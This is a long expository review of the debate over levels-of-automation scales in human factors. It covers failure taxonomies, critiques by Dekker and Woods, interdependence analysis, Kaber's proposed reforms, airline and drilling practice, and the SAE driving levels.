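But Endsley also wanted the list to support her probabilistic version of the lumberjack effect, in which more automation makes such events more likely. That is a claim about rates, which can't be calculated from the list because it doesn't give the number of flights or the level of automation used on them.

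An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 18 of the 26 events had happened on highly automated aircraft and eight on simpler ones. That looks bad for automation. If the highly automated aircraft had made nine million flights and the simpler ones one million, however, the rates would be

18 / 9 = 2 events per million flights, and 8 / 1 = 8 events per million flights.

The simpler aircraft would have had four times the rate. Different numbers of flights could just as easily make the automated aircraft look worse than the raw counts suggest.

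Measuring failure performance requires yet another denominator, the number of times the automation failed, including the times the crew dealt with the failure and landed normally. Accident lists rarely include those cases. Even with good rates, comparisons would be difficult because newer aircraft differ from older ones in much besides automation, and pilots change modes several times in one flight.

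Gawron took the events on the list from a 1996 report by a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team and from the agency's collection of lessons from accidents. Twenty-four of the 26 happened before 1997, and half happened between September 1993 and December 1996. Airliners did not become less automated after that, so the dates mostly reflect when people were compiling cases. Some entries have no obvious connection with automation. For example, the entry for a 2005 runway overrun in Chicago gives only the official finding that the pilots used reverse thrust too late.

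In Gawron's summary, the FAA team found lack of mode awareness in just 6% of the reports it analyzed, which included confidential reports from pilots. The team suggested that the figure was low because people have trouble reporting something they were not aware of. Endsley's figure for mode errors was higher, at 38%, but she included accidental disengagement. Pilots' reports probably understate how common such errors are, and a list of cases chosen for human-factors problems probably overstates it.

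Endsley also used the 26 events to argue against the taxonomy. She saw no clear difference in outcome between kinds of failure, and no evidence that people respond differently to them. The accident list cannot settle this either, because its compilers mostly picked events that had gone badly. If crews usually recover from one kind of failure and seldom from another, the difference will show only in a record that includes the recoveries.

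### Where the fifteen commentaries agreed and disagreed

Skraaning and Jamieson reported broad agreement that the failures used in experiments lack variety and do not represent those operators encounter at work, and that researchers have neglected systemic failures. None of the fifteen commentaries defended current practice. That alone is weak evidence of agreement, but some commentators who opposed Skraaning and Jamieson on other matters, including Endsley, also asked for more realistic failures.

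Several commentators added mechanisms from their own fields. Emilie Roth described how interactions within the automation at Fukushima Daiichi led to different outcomes in similar plants hit by the same disaster. Missy Cummings reported an AI vision system that discarded sensor detections because they did not match expectations. Roth, Cummings and others pointed out that the first version had omitted designers' lack of foresight, and Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that it should be included.

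Researchers agreed much less about how broadly to define failure. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a whole system of people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that the concept becomes less useful as the system's boundaries expand, and worried that the terms "automation failure" and "human performance challenges" might not protect operators from blame. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of the taxonomy in response, but declined to count every bad outcome as an automation failure because experimenters would no longer agree on what they were testing.

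In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Randall Mumaw questioned whether human-factors researchers should classify failures at all. He argued that their main job is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. Operators may not care about the classification either. Van Paassen and colleagues noted that any loss of support looks like an automation failure to operators, even if an engineer would blame a sensor. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that researchers should understand recurring failure mechanisms before choosing remedies, and that better displays are only one remedy.

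Endsley's complaint about missing evidence is harder to answer, and Skraaning and Jamieson conceded it. They have begun simulator experiments at Halden to test whether systemic failures cause trouble for nuclear operators. If people respond similarly to every kind of failure, experimenters can go on using sudden losses of function, and the laboratory evidence for the lumberjack effect applies more widely than its critics think. If responses differ, the meta-analysis covers only part of the problem.

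Dekker and Woods, who had criticized function allocation in 2002, objected to treating only the software as "the automation." They thought this hides the dangers of a "literal-minded" machine and makes the system look more reliable than it is. A literal-minded machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it takes actions that would be right in a different situation. It becomes dangerous when it is also strong (has a lot of authority), silent about what it is doing, and difficult to redirect.

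Skraaning and Jamieson largely accepted this account of the 737 MAX, including the point about boundaries. But they replied that Dekker and Woods tell vivid stories and seldom offer ideas that an experiment could test. They said that reading this literature is briefly satisfying but soon leaves one wanting more.

The complaint has some force, but it seems possible to test the effects of strength and silence. Researchers could give two groups of crews the same MCAS-like function and the same faulty sensor, but clearly indicate to only one group that the function is active. They could then vary how easily the pilots can override it. The level of automation would be nearly the same in every condition, so any large difference in recovery would have to come from something the level leaves out.

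## Do levels misdescribe how people and machines work together?

Designers have to decide what to put on the operator's display and how the operator can correct the software. Some critics think levels of automation could not help with these decisions even if every experiment had confirmed the lumberjack effect, because levels misdescribe what happens when a machine takes over part of a job.

### The substitution argument

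The best-known version of this criticism comes from Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at" and is a nickname for lists like Fitts's. "Abracadabra" was a jibe at the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Function allocation and levels both treat a job as a fixed set of tasks, each of which a designer can give to a person or a machine.
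2. When a machine takes over a task, the rest of the job changes. People acquire new tasks and have to adapt their skills and routines.
3. These changes are differences in kind, so a description of who does how much leaves them out.
4. How well people and machines work together depends heavily on these changes.
5. Therefore, neither a list nor a level can tell a designer how to make them work well together.

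Good evidence shows that automation changes the rest of the job. If the uncrewed aircraft's software starts choosing routes, the operator loses one task but gains several others, such as following what the software is doing, checking that its weather data make sense, deciding when to overrule it and repairing the plan after a bad choice. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* that operators have to do extra monitoring, and they list as myths the beliefs that automation reduces errors and the need for staff and training. In the US nuclear regulator's experiment, people felt more rushed when they had to veto steps than when they had to approve them.

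Employers may also fill the time that automation saves with more work. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's “law of stretched systems”, under which people exploit any improvement to work faster and more intensively. An operator who no longer has to plan routes might get a second aircraft to supervise. Most laboratory experiments cannot show this, because the experimenter fixes the task. Workload could therefore fall in an experiment, as predicted, but not on the job.

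Bradshaw and colleagues also contrast the promised benefits of automation with what they say happens in practice. Automation that should free people's attention gives them more things to track, and automation that should require less knowledge requires new knowledge. The list of contrasts is a useful checklist for designers, but it does not show how often these problems occur or how serious they are. Better performance, one of the promised benefits, is also the most consistent finding of the 2014 meta-analysis, though Bradshaw and colleagues could answer that the gain does not come from simply replacing people with machines.

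Using levels does not clearly require thinking of a job as a fixed set of tasks. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that their critics had made several factual and conceptual errors in describing their model. The model does not seem to need the assumption, because designers using it are supposed to assess how each possible level would affect the operator. That would be pointless if the rest of the operator's job stayed the same. The lumberjack effect is also a prediction about how automation changes people's workload and awareness. Still, Parasuraman and others have used the language of substitution themselves. In a definition quoted by Mackeprang and colleagues, they described automation as the "full or partial replacement" of a function that the operator used to carry out.

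Function allocation can also account for the new work it creates. *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation* treats dividing tasks between people and machines as creating further "teamwork" functions, because they then have to coordinate. It adds that many important effects appear only in simulation or real operation. On this view, a designer can start by allocating tasks, as long as the design work continues afterward.

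The critics are on firmer ground when they say that the finished description leaves the new work out. Suppose a job has eight steps, one after another, and software does half of them. If the software does the first four and a person does the rest, there is one handover. If they take turns, there are seven. The share of automated steps is the same in both cases. If software does *k* of *n* steps and these are scattered at random, the average number of handovers is

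2*k*(*n* − *k*) / *n*.

With eight steps, this number is zero when the job is entirely manual or entirely automated, and peaks at four when half the steps are automated. The intermediate arrangements meant to keep people involved may therefore also demand the most coordination. The model leaves out steps that people and machines work on at the same time. Bradshaw and colleagues say the idea of levels encourages designers to overlook such steps.

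Dekker and Woods's conclusion is too strong if it means that levels can't predict performance. A new bridge changes where people live, work and shop, but engineers can still forecast how many cars will cross it. Changes in an operator's job could likewise affect performance in regular ways that can be predicted from the level, but only observation can show whether they do. The conclusion is more convincing as a claim about design. A designer can know that operators will be slow to take over without knowing how to help them. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

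*The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the problem to the origins of human factors engineering. It argues that the field compared people with machines and used training, design and automation to make people perform more reliably, like machines. This criticism is only partly fair to Fitts, whose list credited people with judgment and improvisation, strengths that don't depend on resembling a machine.

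### Are workload and situation awareness sound concepts?

Dekker and Woods, and later Dekker and Hollnagel, also criticized the concepts researchers use to measure automation's effects. They called situation awareness, workload and trust in automation "folk models", everyday ideas without a strong empirical basis or scientific standing. If they were right, the lumberjack effect would be hard to state, because both the scale and the measures it relates would be questionable.

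This was the main subject of the 2008 reply. Parasuraman and colleagues described a large body of experiments on all three concepts. Researchers can measure the concepts through behavior, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can supplement these measurements with computer models. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can prove claims about them wrong.

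*Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which people operated uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task. Their situation awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose. The result could have gone the other way, so the two concepts are testable. It also complicates the usual explanation of the lumberjack effect, since people may lose track of a process when they have too much to do as well as when they have too little.

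The 2008 defense supports these concepts better than it supports levels. Jamieson and Skraaning measured workload and situation awareness in the experiment they used against the lumberjack effect, so someone can accept both concepts and still reject levels. A concept can also be sound even if a particular measure of it, such as Halden's awareness questionnaire, is poor.

### Is autonomy a single quantity?

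Bradshaw and colleagues made a separate objection about what an autonomy scale is supposed to measure. They argued that "autonomy" has two everyday meanings, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other.

An uncrewed aircraft that can handle almost any storm by itself, but has to wait for approval before every turn, is highly self-sufficient but not very self-directed. The reverse is true of an aircraft that copes badly with ice but may change its route without asking anyone. There is no good answer to which is more autonomous. Bradshaw and colleagues call the first situation under-reliance, because people do not let the machine use its abilities, and the second over-trust. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. A failure would have been so costly that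 a large team of engineers controlled the rovers closely instead of letting them use all their autonomous capabilities.

A defender could answer that the levels of the 1978 scale describe who chooses, whose consent the computer needs and what it has to report. These are closer to self-directedness than to competence, which the scale was never said to measure. On this view, over-trust is the fault of readers who see a high level and assume the machine is good at its job. The mistake is easy to make, though, because engineers usually hope to give a machine more freedom as its abilities improve.

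Self-sufficiency also depends on the circumstances. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a household thermostat does its small task very well without help, but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A scale can partly allow for this by writing the conditions into its levels. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes level 4 of the SAE driving scale as a car performing all the safety-critical driving, but only in certain areas and weather. Including these conditions makes the rating more accurate, but someone still has to determine whether the weather at the time qualifies.

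A machine whose freedom to act matches its ability may still be hard to work with if it is silent and difficult to redirect. Woods (2025) extends this concern to AI agents, arguing that misbehavior has larger consequences as people delegate more authority to more capable software.

The 2013 article is dated in one respect. Bradshaw and colleagues expected even the brightest machines to remain limited in how generally they could reason for the foreseeable future, and said that designers could not hand over tasks requiring sophisticated judgment. General-purpose AI has made both claims much less certain. But the distinction between ability and freedom does not depend on them, because people can give a machine too much freedom whether its abilities are broad or narrow.

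### Can human control and automation both be high?

Scales also tend to put human control and computer automation on a single line, where a designer can increase one only by reducing the other. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, puts them on separate axes, so that a system can be high on both.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Cameras, surgical robots |
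| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, defensive weapons |

Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks, but not for every task. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people who play the piano want to play it themselves. Too much human control can also be dangerous, which is why some railways have equipment that stops drivers from taking curves too fast.

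Surgical robots are the most persuasive example. They let a surgeon cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach, so the surgeon has more control over the result even though the machine does more of the work. A level of automation describes who chooses and who acts, but not how closely the outcome matches what the person wanted.

Other examples depend on combining different functions. A camera may set the exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph. But for one decision at one moment, there is often still a trade-off between human and machine control. An operator has less say over a route if the aircraft flies it unless stopped than if the aircraft waits for consent.

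The four-stage model can already describe many such combinations, such as an aircraft that flies whichever route the operator picks. Shneiderman accepts that stages refine the older scale, but thinks they still imply that designers should aim for full automation. This seems unfair, because designers using the model set an upper limit on automation as well as a lower one. The implication may come more from how people have used the scales. Shneiderman himself reports that Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

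Using two axes also doesn't solve the problem of classification. Someone still has to decide how much control a person has, and the engineers at Halden could not even settle how automated six scenarios were. The limit of acceptable automation is also unclear. Shneiderman says defensive weapons may need to act without human intervention, but he also blames excessive autonomy for the Patriot missile system's shooting down of two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. Both judgments may be right, but a designer could not have used the chart to determine in advance where acceptable autonomy becomes excessive.

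### Interdependence analysis

Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) proposed to stop asking how much automation a system has. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that function allocation, adjustable autonomy and other ways of designing cooperation all used levels of autonomy as their benchmark. Their *Coactive Design* (2014) set out a method for designing robots that work interdependently with people. In 2018, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich presented the method's analytical tool, interdependence analysis, as an alternative to levels.

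IHMC (2017) defines interdependence as the complementary relationships that people and machines use to manage their dependencies on each other. Some dependencies are required, as when an aircraft cannot detect that its radar has iced over and someone else must notice. Others are opportunistic, as when the software could manage alone but the operator knows a quicker route.

The designer divides the work into subtasks and asks the same questions about each one:

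- Who can do it?
- Who can support whoever is doing it?
- What must each of them be able to observe, predict and direct for that support to work?

The answers become requirements for the displays, controls and software. *Coactive Design* calls the three parts of the last question observability, predictability and directability. They apply in both directions, because the software may also need information from the operator.

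Two invented aircraft show what this adds to a level. Both are at level 6 on the 1978 scale, because the software chooses a route around the storm and flies it unless the operator objects within 30 seconds. They also have the same profile on the four-stage model. Aircraft A's radar can ice over and then show clear sky, but its operator has satellite pictures. Aircraft B's radar is reliable, but its software has no information about rescue helicopters working in the valleys below, which its operator hears about by radio.

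| | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask that needs support | Locating the storm | Keeping clear of the helicopters |
| What the operator must observe | The software's radar picture next to the satellite picture | The planned route and the valleys in use |
| What the operator must predict | When the aircraft will reach the area where the pictures disagree | When the aircraft will enter each valley |
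| What the operator must be able to direct | Where the software places the storm | Which valleys the software avoids, and until when |
| What the software needs from the operator | A warning that the radar is unreliable | The place and time of each closure |

The veto at level 6 is inadequate for both aircraft. If the operator of aircraft A rejects a route through the storm, the software's radar picture still shows clear sky, so the software may choose another route through the same storm. If the operator of aircraft B rejects a route through one valley, the software may choose the next valley, where another helicopter is working. Giving aircraft B the side-by-side weather pictures from aircraft A would not prevent this.

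Someone who favors levels could fairly reply that no competent engineer would stop at "level 6". An ordinary hazard study would probably find the iced radar, and Parasuraman and his co-authors never offered a level as a complete specification. The example therefore shows that a level is not enough, but not that it is useless. Interdependence analysis has the advantage of raising these questions for every subtask, including those no one thought were hazardous.

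Choosing one of ten levels is plainly quicker than analysing thoroughly how the parties work together. Suppose a designer considers every pairing of one party doing a subtask with another supporting it, and asks what each of the two must observe, predict and direct. With *s* subtasks and *n* parties, that makes 6*sn*(*n* − 1) questions. One operator and one computer sharing 20 subtasks produce 240 questions, while a crew of three and a computer produce 1,440. Most of the answers would be trivial, and a sensible designer would skip many of the questions, but the analysis would still take longer.

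Shneiderman objects to the thinking behind the method. He argues that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners" and should support what people do. This disagreement matters less than it might seem, because an operator needs to know what the radar is showing whether the aircraft is regarded as a teammate or a tool. Bradshaw and colleagues also agree that only people can bear responsibility for the consequences.

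Researchers who use levels have taken up some of the same ideas. According to slides hosted by NASA, greater transparency about what the automation is doing can reduce the harm from failures at higher degrees of automation without losing the benefits. The 2014 meta-analysis and the nuclear study of a more transparent display provide little support for this claim. Interdependence analysis might do better by identifying which information a particular subtask needs, but researchers still have to test this.

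### Does the alternative produce better designs?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison in which some designers used interdependence analysis, others used levels, and operators then tried the results. The nuclear industry has shown interest in interdependence analysis. *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) describes plans at Idaho National Laboratory to allocate functions in several steps, one of which examines how people and automation depend on each other. Researchers had already used a related technique, a map of the decisions operators make, in a major safety upgrade at a US plant, where it helped them set standards for judging whether operators could still perform important manual actions. The upgrade shows that engineers can use such techniques on real equipment, but not that the resulting design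 is better than one produced by another method.

A proper comparison would be expensive because each design team counts as one case, no matter how many operators test its product. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a large difference between methods (*d* = 0.8), researchers would need about 26 teams per method, or 52 in all. Levels do not appear to have passed such a test either. Experimenters have compared systems with different levels of automation, which is not the same as comparing designers who used levels with designers who did not.

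A smaller experiment could test the reasoning in the two-aircraft example. Operators of each aircraft would get controls for either correcting the storm's position or closing valleys. If interdependence analysis is right, each set of controls should help on only one aircraft. That result would support the analysis of those aircraft, but it would not show that designers usually find the right requirements.

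Mackeprang and colleagues considered coactive design and other cooperative approaches when planning their annotation software. They accepted much of the case against substitution but chose the framework of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens because they thought none of the alternatives gave clear guidance. Bradshaw and colleagues had criticized levels for the same lack of guidance.

Jamieson and Skraaning had a similar experience with levels when they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many automatic agents or a single one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should interact with the automation. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels. In their view, that research encourages designers to act as if their only option were to adjust the level and see how performance, awareness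 and workload change.

But they also warned against replacing levels with another single idea, such as teamwork or trust, because that could restrict designers just as much. A designer might use an interdependence analysis to specify everything on an uncrewed aircraft operator's display and still not know whether the operator could supervise three aircraft at once. To find out, the designer would need to measure workload, one of the concepts Dekker and Woods had dismissed.

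## Should levels be refined, kept as a rough guide or dropped?

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to how researchers should model the interaction between people and automation. David Kaber, who had built a ten-level scale with Endsley two decades earlier, wrote the opening article and wanted to repair levels of automation. Some of the researchers who replied wanted to add to levels or use something else, and Jamieson and Skraaning were ready to drop them.

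### Kaber's diagnosis and remedy

By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given conflicting results, and that a level is of little use to designers if nobody can connect its description to what people actually do. EE World Online, which summarized the issue, lists some conceptual criticisms he noted: designers should not use some levels at all, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they do not address the right design question.

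The title of Kaber's article calls the scales "presumptive". Anyone who assigns a level presumes that the operator performs the role it describes. If an uncrewed aircraft flies its chosen route unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, the presumption is that someone examines the route in that time. An operator supervising two aircraft might let every route through unexamined. Each aircraft would then in practice be choosing its own route, but its level would be the same.

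Kaber proposed making the levels descriptive. In a 2019 talk, he said each level should come with an account of its likely effects on performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He used SAE International's driving levels as an example. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person has to take over when the car signals. Kaber thought level 3 should involve the person more, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings, monitoring the system and intervening.

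His version of level 3 has its own problem. A driver who has been watching the road will be better prepared to take over, but people are bad at watching for long when little happens. Researchers have to test whether drivers cope better after monitoring badly or after not monitoring at all, because a more detailed description is only as reliable as the data behind it.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the data would ever exist. They cited a 1985 review by Price, who thought that function allocation needed large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to each new design, and that such data would probably never be available. They read Kaber as asking for finer-grained levels, which would need even more data.

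Doubling the number of levels in a scale can require about eight times as many crews to test it, by this report's own calculation. Suppose researchers want to know how crews in one kind of control room handle a first failure at each of six levels. Each level needs its own crews, because a first failure can surprise a crew only once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) between adjacent levels, the researchers need about 64 crews per level, or 384 in all, compared with eight in Halden's best-known experiment. If the researchers split the scale into 12 levels and the difference between adjacent levels is half as large, they need about 252 crews per level, or 3,024 in all.

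Records from systems already in use might be cheaper. Kaber proposed drawing on data from older systems and adding results from new ones as people use them. Burns (2018), in *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up*, agreed with Kaber's article and also saw opportunities in large-scale data collection, richer models and more field studies. This approach could work for cars, which are numerous and collect a lot of data. But if drivers mostly use automation on easy roads, the higher levels will look safer than they are.

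### What the other contributors wanted

Christopher Wickens thought the existing theory could be adapted. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off between routine and failure performance could address some of Kaber's concerns. The two changes could solve different problems. A simpler model might drop most of the levels and keep one boundary, such as the step from analyzing information to selecting an action. A more elaborate model might include factors that reduce the harm from failures, such as better displays.

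The simple version would be easier to use and easier to prove wrong, which is an advantage in a theory. But the evidence for a sharp change at that boundary came mainly from two experiments on one simulator in Berlin. The elaborate version could be more accurate, but every added condition gives its defenders another way to explain a failed prediction.

Endsley would keep levels as one consideration among several. Her model of how people oversee automation also covers the interface and other aspects of the interaction. Her slides in *Situation awareness and the future of automation* list the level as one design choice, along with which function to automate and when. For example, two aircraft at the same level might both fly a route unless the operator objects, but one might do this for the whole flight and the other only when the operator is busy. Their operators could differ considerably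 in how well they understand the situation.

This fits the mixed experimental results better than a model based only on level, but it also means that knowing the level is not enough to forecast performance. The slides describe Endsley's automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. More automation can still reduce expected harm. If failures drop from one flight in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and each does five times as much harm because the operator is less prepared, the expected harm from failures halves.

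Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale, expected much less of levels than many of their users do. EE World Online quotes him as writing that a science of function allocation "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would still depend mostly on experience, art and repeated trial and error. His book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says that he and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never meant them as guidance for designers.

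The scale did that job well. If Sheridan is right, a design team can still use levels to list the arrangements it might try, but has to try them to find out which is best. Those trials require measurements, so research on workload and situation awareness would still be very useful.

John Lee, in commentary on cars that EE World Online also quotes, thought designers might gain more from looking at a system from several angles than from refining one account of how the work is divided. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes him making the same point as Dekker and Woods, that automation creates new work. One perspective he recommended was network analysis, which examines how the people and machines in an environment affect each other. An automated car joining a busy road, for example, competes for gaps with other drivers and perhaps other automated cars, but its level describes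 only how work is divided inside the car. Lee concluded only that levels may not be sufficient for many systems.

In his 2019 talk, Kaber also summarized the positions of several others:

| Contributor | Main concern | What designers should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Burns | Levels may not keep up with the pace of development | The demands of the work, together with the degree of automation |
| Naikar | Levels record who does what, not who could do it, and ignore changes over time | What each person or machine is able to do, and where their abilities overlap |
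| Cummings | Levels classify systems but do not help to design them | The expertise each task requires and how uncertain the conditions are |
| Kirlik | People adapt to a system and may not use it as designers intended | How people really behave, for example when they settle for a good-enough solution |
| Miller | Levels omit details that designers need | How people and automation can negotiate who does what |
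| Johnson and colleagues | Designers need to know how people and automation depend on each other | Interdependence at each step of the work |

Kaber then tried to combine nearly all of these ideas in one timetable. Designers would use the original levels when forming a concept, descriptive levels during detailed design, interdependence analysis when testing prototypes, and studies of how people adapt once the system was in use. Kaber recommended five methods for the concept phase alone and noted that some of the methods in the timetable were still under development. He gave no evidence that a team following it would do better than one that built an early prototype and tested it.

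### Is a flawed tool better than none?

Jamieson and Skraaning thought it was probably too late to save levels. They said Kaber wanted to keep levels because they are "handy" and because they are the best thing human-factors researchers can offer designers, who should not discard them before a replacement exists. They answered that a model with poor predictive value cannot be very handy. They called the second reason false and said it gets in the way of finding alternatives.

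They relied partly on Jordan's 1963 argument about function allocation. When a field is stuck despite hard work, Jordan wrote, faulty concepts are a more likely cause than missing facts. Kaber had described research on levels as in its infancy, and they replied that the infancy had lasted 65 years. That figure is unfair to the ten-level scale, which was only 40 years old, because it counts from Fitts's list.

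Whether a replacement is necessary depends on what people use levels for. Jamieson and Skraaning are right about levels as a theory, because showing that a theory makes bad predictions doesn't require a better one. Whether to use levels as a design tool depends on what designers would do without them. They would probably study similar systems, build a prototype and watch operators use it.

A table of levels is therefore useful if it helps a team discard bad options early, but harmful if the team uses it to avoid testing. Suppose a team would pick the better of two designs 60% of the time using a table and 90% of the time using a simulator trial. The table is better than tossing a coin, but a team that uses it instead of the trial will choose the worse design four times as often.

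Jamieson and Skraaning's own approach also has a gap. They prefer to build up knowledge from prototypes and realistic experiments, because they think complex systems are essentially unpredictable. But the designers of the next control room have to decide which earlier results apply to it, so they need some way to describe how similar two systems are. Jamieson and Skraaning also accept that levels may give valid and useful predictions for simple work, which some designers could lose if everyone dropped levels.

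In practice, the two sides are closer than their argument suggests. Kaber's timetable puts the original scales in the concept phase, and Jamieson and Skraaning say designers may find that levels do not survive beyond that phase. Both sides would allow a rough label in early discussions. They disagree mainly over whether researchers should spend years trying to turn the label into a forecasting tool.

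### Airlines and drilling engineers

In 2013 a working group on flight-deck automation reported to the FAA that several airlines had written policies for pilots that rigidly defined levels of automation and arranged them in a simple hierarchy. After training pilots and flying under these policies, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can separately select the autopilot, the flight director (which shows them how to steer), the autothrottle and the flight management system (which computes the route).

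If each of these four features could be on or off, pilots would have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A ladder that adds one feature at a time has only five rungs, so it leaves out 11 combinations. Some of those would make no sense in a real cockpit, but others are useful. The working group noted that some policies told pilots who were confused about the automation to switch all of it off. It thought that on some aircraft they might do better to disengage the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust control on.

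The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. They kept only the two extremes, everything on and everything off, according to Kathy Abbott, a human-factors adviser at the FAA. In *Some lessons learned about pilots and flight deck automated systems*, Abbott concluded that levels are useful for communicating ideas about automated systems but can be hard to put into practice. She recommended that airlines write policies about managing the aircraft's path, with automation as one tool for doing so. The FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10* later addressed the same issue.

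This is good evidence that a single scale does not suit a cockpit where pilots can select features separately, but it is little evidence about whether levels predict performance. The working group relied on interviews and other reports, did not say how many airlines had changed their policies, and did not show that flying became safer after the changes. Abbott also co-wrote the 2013 report, so her article is not independent confirmation.

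The evidence from oil and gas drilling is weaker still. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers at which Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, presented two levels-of-automation scales, the 1978 one and Endsley and Kaber's. Chapman said that the society's group on drilling automation had been reviewing such levels over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, checked that he had understood, and Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

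The engineers had spent some time on the idea, so their rejection deserves some weight. But the account comes from one of the idea's leading critics, who did not report how many people were in the room. People may also stay silent because they have no opinion. The engineers could have had good reasons for rejecting levels, but Jamieson and Skraaning do not report any.

### Driving levels are assigned, not measured

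Road vehicles are the main example on the other side, and Kaber cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence that they are useful. The standard, known as J3016, is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
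| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and intervenes when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under certain conditions and copes with its own failures | Does not have to take over |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Does not have to take over |

SAE first issued the standard in 2014. The latest version dates from April 2021, and SAE wrote it with the international standards body ISO, which publishes its own edition. In October 2025, the ISO/SAE catalogue entry listed that edition as due for revision.

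In the 2018 version, SAE says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent (quoted by Canellas and Haga). The 2021 version likewise defines a person's role by how designers expect the system to work, not necessarily by what the person does, so someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

Under SAE International's standard, the designer assigns a car's level, and the driver's behavior doesn't change it. This is central to the case for the standard because it keeps responsibility where the designer put it. If levels depended on behavior, a driver who fell asleep in a level 2 car could turn it into a level 4 car and no longer count as its driver. SAE International argues that the levels clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers define what a law covers, give engineers a framework for specifications and save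 time in discussion. None of these uses requires the levels to predict how well people drive.

The same purpose explains why SAE International leaves out automatic emergency braking, an omission that Jamieson and Skraaning had criticized. The brakes act briefly and do not change who is driving. SAE also applies a level to whichever feature is in use, so a machine with many modes does not need a single level. One car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in town.

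Letting the manufacturer assign the level also makes agreement easy, because everyone can copy its answer. But then nobody can show that the level is wrong by observing the car and its driver. A company could sell a car that handles nearly every journey alone, declare it level 2, and leave the driver responsible for whatever goes wrong. Kaber's descriptive levels would at least show whether drivers were doing the supervision the company expected.

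Canellas and Haga think level 2 gives people a job they cannot do. They compare it to a project in which only your teammate gets the instructions, but you may have to finish the work at any moment, without warning, and you get all the blame if the team fails. They argue that fatal crashes at level 2 were foreseeable, so manufacturers should not put all the blame on drivers. Vasta and Biondi pooled studies and found that drivers looked away from the road more when automation was on, which gives Canellas and Haga's view some support.

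However, Canellas and Haga counted crashes without comparing crash rates, and they did not show that the scale caused companies to build level 2 cars. Their argument is mainly against the design that level 2 describes, and a regulator could use the same label to ban that design. Their argument about how governments use the levels is stronger. SAE says its standard imposes no requirements, but the US road safety regulator adopted the levels as its categories. When Canellas and Haga wrote in 2020, many states allowed cars up to level 2 without formal regulation. A manufacturer's own description of its product could therefore help determine which rules applied.

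Toshiyuki Inagaki and Sheridan raised a different problem with Level 3 in 2018. According to slides from the University of Tsukuba, under the standard the person is expected to respond to the car's request for help, and in the standard's basic model the automation disengages some time after the request. If the person has not responded by then, the automation may disengage with nobody driving the car.

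Other critics object to how much the six levels leave out. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022), an FAA engineer's paper on aviation automation, starts with three driving tasks: steering, controlling speed, and responding to objects and events. Each can take place in normal operation or as a fallback, and each of those six combinations also requires a judgment about whether conditions are suitable, which makes 12 functions. If a person or a machine could perform each function independently, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 possible arrangements. Many would be absurd, but six levels can only summarize the rest.

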